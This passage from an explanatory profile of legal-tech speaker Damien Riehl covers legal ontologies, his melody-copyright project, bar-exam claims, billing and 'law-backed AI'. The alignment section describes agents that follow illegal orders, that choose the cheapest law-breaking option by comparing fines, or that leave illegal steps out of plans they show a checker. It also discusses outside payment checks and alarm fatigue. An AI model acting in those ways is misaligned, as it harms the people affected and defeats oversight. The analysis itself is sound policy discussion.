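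Riehl claims more broadly on his website that knowledge graphs (networks of linked concepts) and language models together beat "either alone". He made the same case in *LEGAL AGENTS! Using both (1) LLMs and (2) Symbolic AI (GOFAI)*, a talk at a Minnesota technology conference in May 2025. A fair test would give one model the same legal questions with and without the tags and compare its mistakes, which the speed test does not do.

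The products companies are buying and building offer some indirect support. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, is hiring a team of attorney-editors. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a legal publisher, is linking its laws, rulings and commentaries into a knowledge graph for AI to use. Jones Day (2026), a large American law firm, is adopting Ontonomi, an ontology from the software company Draftwise, starting with mergers and private equity. All three have access to capable language models and still think structured legal data is worth paying for. But their announcements are also marketing, and don't show how much the structure improves the results.

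They also don't show that the industry wants one shared standard. Ontonomi is Draftwise's product, and Jones Day is using it to organize its own knowledge. SALI and FOLIO have competition even among open standards. Legal IT Insider's *Tiger Eye embeds noslegal’s taxonomy in its Blueprint Knowledge Management platform* (2026) describes noslegal, another nonprofit project that has developed its own classification with law firms and in-house legal teams since 2020.

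Some differences between vocabularies may be hard to remove because a list of legal concepts is not entirely neutral. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Shanklin, Novelli, Sartor & Floridi on Legal AI Architectures* (2026), Grant Shanklin and colleagues argue that choices about how to represent legal knowledge correspond, to varying degrees, to contested positions in legal theory. As a mild example, one group of editors could reasonably merge the demurrer with the motion to dismiss, while another could keep them separate. A firm and its client whose vocabularies differ in this way will still need to translate between them and will lose some detail when they do.

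## How Riehl came to speak widely on AI

Riehl first became known outside the legal profession for a music project. In August 2019, a month after starting at Fastcase, he gave a TEDx talk in Minneapolis about All the Music, which he had created with Noah Rubin, another musician and programmer. The video came out the following January and appeared on TED's main site in 2022, according to All the Music's *Press*. They gave away every melody their program generated. Creative Commons' *Open Minds Podcast* (2022) describes their motive as frustration with lawsuits over accidental copying.

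### Counting melodies

The program recorded every 12-note melody that uses eight pitches, at a rate of 300,000 melodies a second, according to Input's *Algorithm found every possible pop melody*. Eight pitches are enough for a C major scale from one C to the next. A program can list the melodies the way an odometer counts miles. It starts with the lowest pitch 12 times, runs the last note through all eight pitches, raises the note before it by one step and repeats. Two notes give 64 melodies, three give 512 and 12 give 8^12, or 68,719,476,736. At the reported speed, recording them all would take just over two and a half days.

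This was the first release, and early coverage, including an article in The Atlantic, put the total at 68 billion. Riehl now puts it at 471 billion. A thirteenth note would have brought the total to about 550 billion, so he and Rubin probably added sets with other scales or lengths.

The collection does not contain every possible melody, although Riehl told his Texas audience in June 2026 that it holds "every melody that's ever been and ever can be". "The Star-Spangled Banner", for instance, goes above the octave on its seventh note, and the first release also ignored rhythm. Riehl's argument is stronger for the short fragments that lawsuits often concern. Eight pitches allow fewer than 17 million different eight-note fragments, while the large streaming services carry more than 100 million tracks, so some songwriters are bound to use the same eight notes without having heard each other's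 work.

Riehl and Rubin released the melodies under CC0, a legal tool for giving up copyright. In *471 billion melodies*, on his website, Riehl argues that this works whether or not a melody can be copyrighted, because either the project has given that copyright away or the melody was always free. He also argued in the talk that the melodies are only numbers and that "under copyright law, numbers are facts", as quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Every Pop Melody Possible Is Now in the Public Domain* (2020).

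The argument has a gap because US copyright requires some human creativity. Listing every combination by program involves no creative choice, so the resulting melodies probably have no copyright, while a songwriter who chooses the same 12 notes may own a copyright in them. Similarly, novelists would keep their rights even if a program printed every possible sequence of letters. Even if Riehl and Rubin owned their melodies, copyright law lets two people who independently create the same thing each own their version, and CC0 gives up only the rights of the person who applies it.

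TechnoLlama's *Can someone copyright every possible melody* also reports the claim that plaintiffs would have to prove they had not taken their melodies from the database. The claim could matter only for songs written after the database was released, and a court would be unlikely to presume that a songwriter had searched 68 billion files for a melody.

### Did defendants start winning after the talk?

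Riehl writes on his website that defendants in melody lawsuits "routinely lost" before his talk and then began to win with the argument he had made on stage. He names Led Zeppelin, Katy Perry and Ed Sheeran.

| Song | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Led Zeppelin, "Stairway to Heaven" | Won before a jury in June 2016. An appeals panel ordered a new trial in 2018, but a larger panel restored the verdict in March 2020. | The jury did not find the songs similar enough in their protected elements. |
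| Katy Perry, "Dark Horse" | Lost before a jury in July 2019. The judge overturned the verdict in March 2020, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. | The eight-note pattern was too commonplace to protect. |
| Ed Sheeran, "Shape of You" (UK) | Won in April 2022. | The judge found that Sheeran had not copied. |
| Ed Sheeran, "Thinking Out Loud" (US) | Won before a jury in May 2023. | The jury found that Sheeran had created the song independently. |

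The jury in Led Zeppelin's case reached its verdict three years before the talk. The trial judge had told jurors that copyright does not protect common elements such as arpeggios or short sequences of three notes, which is close to Riehl's argument. The idea dates back to at least 1940, when a federal appeals court in New York rejected a songwriter's claim partly because only a few of the possible arrangements of notes are pleasing, so simple tunes will recur by chance.

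Perry's case fits Riehl's account best. Perry lost just before the talk and won after it because the notes were commonplace, but the judge was following the Led Zeppelin ruling of a week earlier. Sheeran's two trial victories depended on whether he had copied anyone, and the American trial was mostly about chords. In 2023, a judge dismissed a related American suit because the chords and their rhythm were too common to protect, which is closer to Riehl's point.

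Riehl acknowledged in 2023 that no one had cited the project. He was right about where the courts were heading, but he didn't influence their direction.

### AI and the Minnesota bar

Riehl became a speaker through All the Music, which gave him a good story to tell about computers and creative work. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he had a subject that many lawyers wanted to hear about. He says the Financial Times named him one of six champions of generative AI innovation, and by his own count he had given 251 talks by June 2026.

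In Minnesota, Riehl took up the question of whether it is illegal for a chatbot to help people with legal problems. Most states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a licence. Riehl (2024) notes in *A profession at the crossroads* that Minnesota's statute covers preparing legal documents as well as giving legal advice. Anyone may publish legal information, such as the text of a statute or a treatise on it. Riehl asks whether the distinction between information and advice still makes sense.

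The distinction between legal information and legal advice made more sense when information came in books. A tenant could read how much notice a landlord must give but had to apply the rule alone or pay a lawyer to do it. A language model will answer the general question and, if the tenant types in the date on the notice, work out whether the notice came too late. The second answer looks like advice, though it comes from the same software as the first.

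Riehl became chair of the Minnesota State Bar Association's working group on AI and unauthorized practice, according to 2Civility's *Speaker Bio*, and now leads the association's AI committee. The committee wants a regulatory sandbox, in which approved providers may offer services that the usual rules would forbid while regulators watch for harm. It was still setting up the sandbox in June 2026. Utah opened one for legal services in 2020. Riehl was interested in the idea before ChatGPT came out. Legal Talk Network lists a March 2022 interview with him and Lori Gonzalez about their conference talk on sandboxes.

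An October 2024 article by Riehl about this work, "AI + MSBA: Building Minnesota's Legal Future", won an author's award from the bar association. A federal judge in Minnesota then cited it on 10 January 2025 in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to the state's law on election deepfakes. The judge excluded a declaration by the state's expert on AI and misinformation, which contained citations that an AI model had invented. The judge cited Riehl's article to support a remark, incidental to the ruling, that AI could change legal practice for the better.

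Riehl also advises courts, and says he has worked with the supreme courts of Colorado, Arizona and Louisiana. He told the Texas lawyers that courts face a "deluge" of cases because people without lawyers now use AI, and that judges will need AI to keep up. This complicates his case for cheaper legal help, because a tenant who can now file a defence still needs someone to read it, and the number of judges has not grown with the number of filings.

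### Work made of words

In his standard talk, Riehl says that lawyers take in words, analyse them and produce more words, and that AI can now do all three. His usual evidence is the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to get a licence. He says GPT-3.5 beat about 10% of human test-takers and GPT-4 beat 90%.

The 90% figure, which OpenAI reported in March 2023, was too high. Eric Martínez showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that it came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time takers, and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it was around the 48th. The correction is now only of historical interest because later models are far better, and Riehl says AI today gets every question right.

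Riehl also overstated how much cheaper machines are at contract review. He cited a 2023 comparison in which humans were 93% accurate at $76 a document and machines were 95% accurate at $1.25, and he called the machines 300 times cheaper. At those prices, they are about 61 times cheaper, which would still be enough to change who does the work.

Riehl expects legal work to move to what he calls an agentic law firm, also the subject of a 2026 article. One AI agent reads the client's files and matches the facts to the elements of each claim, another criticizes the draft as a partner would, and a third argues the other side. A judge agent and a jury agent then decide. This process can run a thousand times before a human sees anything. The criticism should expose gaps in an argument. The thousand verdicts are less useful as a forecast because they measure the model's consistency, and any error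 in how it models the judge will recur in every run.

The role left for lawyers is less settled. Riehl told the Texas audience that clients will still pay for judgment, for knowledge of a particular judge and for someone to bear the risk. Lawyerist Podcast's *Ethics, Judgment, and Trust in a World of Legal AI* (2026) introduced a conversation with him by suggesting that intuition, trust and integrity may matter more than ever. But he and Horace Wu argued in *We Crossed the Point of No Return Long Ago*, an episode of their podcast Further Comments, that each of these may erode as AI improves.

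### Fees and the 92%

Riehl urges firms to keep their junior lawyers and have them use AI to serve people who now go without help. He says 92% of legal needs are unmet "because we're too expensive". The number probably comes from a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The report found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them, so the figure doesn't cover people with higher incomes. Many of the low-income Americans never looked for a lawyer, and cost was only one of their reasons. Lower fees won't help people who don't realize their problem is legal, though a free chatbot might.

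Riehl argues that cheaper legal work need not shrink the profession. He cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people sometimes use so much more of it that total resource use rises. If a $1,000 call to a lawyer cost $100, he says, a client might call every day and spend $1,500 or $2,000. The client would have to call 15 to 20 times as often, which is possible for a small business with constant questions but unlikely for someone getting divorced. Riehl's other example, LED bulbs, counts against his argument, because American homes use less electricity for lighting than they did before LEDs.

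His advice on fees follows from the same fall in costs. At $300 an hour, a ten-hour task costs the client $3,000. If AI cuts the work to two hours, a firm that bills by the hour earns $600. If the firm instead charges a flat fee of $2,000, the client still saves $1,000 and the firm makes $1,000 for each hour worked. A firm that bills by the hour can't honestly charge for the old ten hours. Riehl told Above the Law that billing ten hours for a task AI does in two minutes may no longer be reasonable, and the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance limits hourly bills to time spent.

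Riehl therefore expects flat fees to grow from about 10% of a typical firm's billing to perhaps 60% or 70%, the share he gives for the four largest accounting firms. Smaller firms were not moving toward flat fees in 2026. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that small and midsize firms billing only by the hour outnumbered those billing only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees had declined over the year. One year does not refute a long-term forecast, and Riehl was talking about shares of revenue rather than numbers of firms. But these firms handle much of the work for individuals that he wants to make cheaper.

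He also promises firms more than the market may allow. He compares hourly billing to a price-fixing ring, which collapses when one member cuts prices and takes the others' customers. By that logic, a rival would soon offer the $2,000 task for $1,000, and clients would gain most of the savings. That would help access to justice but leave less money for the lawyers in his audience.

### Law-backed AI

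Riehl uses the term "law-backed AI" for AI that is grounded in statutes, regulations and cases and checks its actions against them. He presents it as an answer to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI act on human values.

1. People disagree about values, so "human values" is not a usable instruction for a machine.
2. Societies already have a way to act together despite such disagreement, which is law. Riehl says it has done this for 800 years, presumably counting from Magna Carta in 1215.
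3. Law exists as text, and AI can read it.
4. An AI agent should therefore consult the law before each action and alert a human if the action would break it.

Riehl gives the example of an agent told to start a business. It forms a company, designs a product, runs advertisements and opens a bank account, and it could break a law at every step. He compares the check to a fence at the top of a cliff, and lawsuits to an ambulance at the bottom.

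Laws also conflict. Riehl describes a friend, a lawyer at a large cloud company, who must take down Nazi material under German law but, according to Riehl, must leave it up under Texas law. He suggests that AI could compare the penalties and find the "least worst option", as lawyers do.

The conflict is real but narrower than he suggests. Germany bans the public use of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it leaves private companies free to delete what they like. A 2021 Texas law bars the largest social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, but it has been in litigation for most of the time since it passed, and it does not cover ordinary cloud storage. A company can often comply with the law in both places by blocking the material only in Germany. A good legal check would test for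 that option before comparing fines.

An agent that compares fines and picks the cheapest violation treats fines as the price of breaking the law, and a rich company could afford to break many laws. Riehl's fourth step, stopping and alerting a person, is safer.

A more basic objection is that an AI can have accurate information about the law and still break it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* (2025) of "AI henchmen", agents that follow orders from the people they serve even when that means committing crimes. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Riehl's database could give such an agent information about what the law requires, but the refusal has to come from training or from outside controls.

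An outside control would work best if the agent could not get around it. An agent that describes its own plans to the checker can leave out the illegal part. A bank could instead hold each payment until separate software had examined it. This would also fit the view in the Lawyerist interview that verification matters more than transparency, since nobody needs to understand how a model works to see where it sent the money. But if the software wrongly flagged 1% of lawful actions, an agent that took 5,000 of them would interrupt its owner with 50 false alarms, and the owner might stop reading the warnings.

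Law can also be unjust. American law once required people to return escaped slaves, and a machine that obeyed the law would have helped. John Nay made an earlier and more detailed case for learning values from law in *Law Informs Code* (2022). He replies that democratic law, though imperfect, is more legitimate than values chosen by a company's engineers, and that citizens can change it. O'Keefe and colleagues would focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A machine could then disobey bad minor rules, but this wouldn't solve a case like slavery, where the injustice was in the constitution itself.

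Riehl goes beyond Nay's reply, which depends on democracy. He suggests that an AI with the laws of 110 countries could choose the decision that fits most of the countries with the largest populations. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so its rules on political speech would strongly influence a decision made in Texas. Asking which law applies would avoid this.

### The Vatican

Riehl doesn't think law is enough by itself and wants agents to consult religious traditions too. In one of his examples, a company is deciding whether to lay off 40% of its staff. Federal law generally requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. That requirement doesn't settle whether the layoff is right, a question that a good deal of Catholic social teaching addresses.

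Riehl spoke at the Vatican in November 2025 and says he and a priest who programs are now preparing material from its archives for AI. In *AI + Human Values*, on his website, he describes himself as one of the leaders of the new Catholic Digital Commons Foundation, which publishes free software for religious communities. One of its projects, the Catholic Semantic Canon, applies the method of his legal ontologies to Catholic texts.

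This could serve a Catholic hospital or school that wants advice consistent with its teaching. It can't fill the role Riehl gives to law, because a country's law binds everyone there, while a church's teaching has authority only for people who accept it. An agent that serves the public would need a rule for choosing among faiths, which brings back the disagreement in his first premise.

In October 2026 Riehl was a guest on an episode called "Could artificial intelligence destroy us all?", which ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Archive* lists among its podcasts. The listings don't include his answer. In Texas that June, he had mostly warned about more immediate dangers, such as AI agents that break the law and employers that use AI to cut staff, and had said he was "on team abundance".
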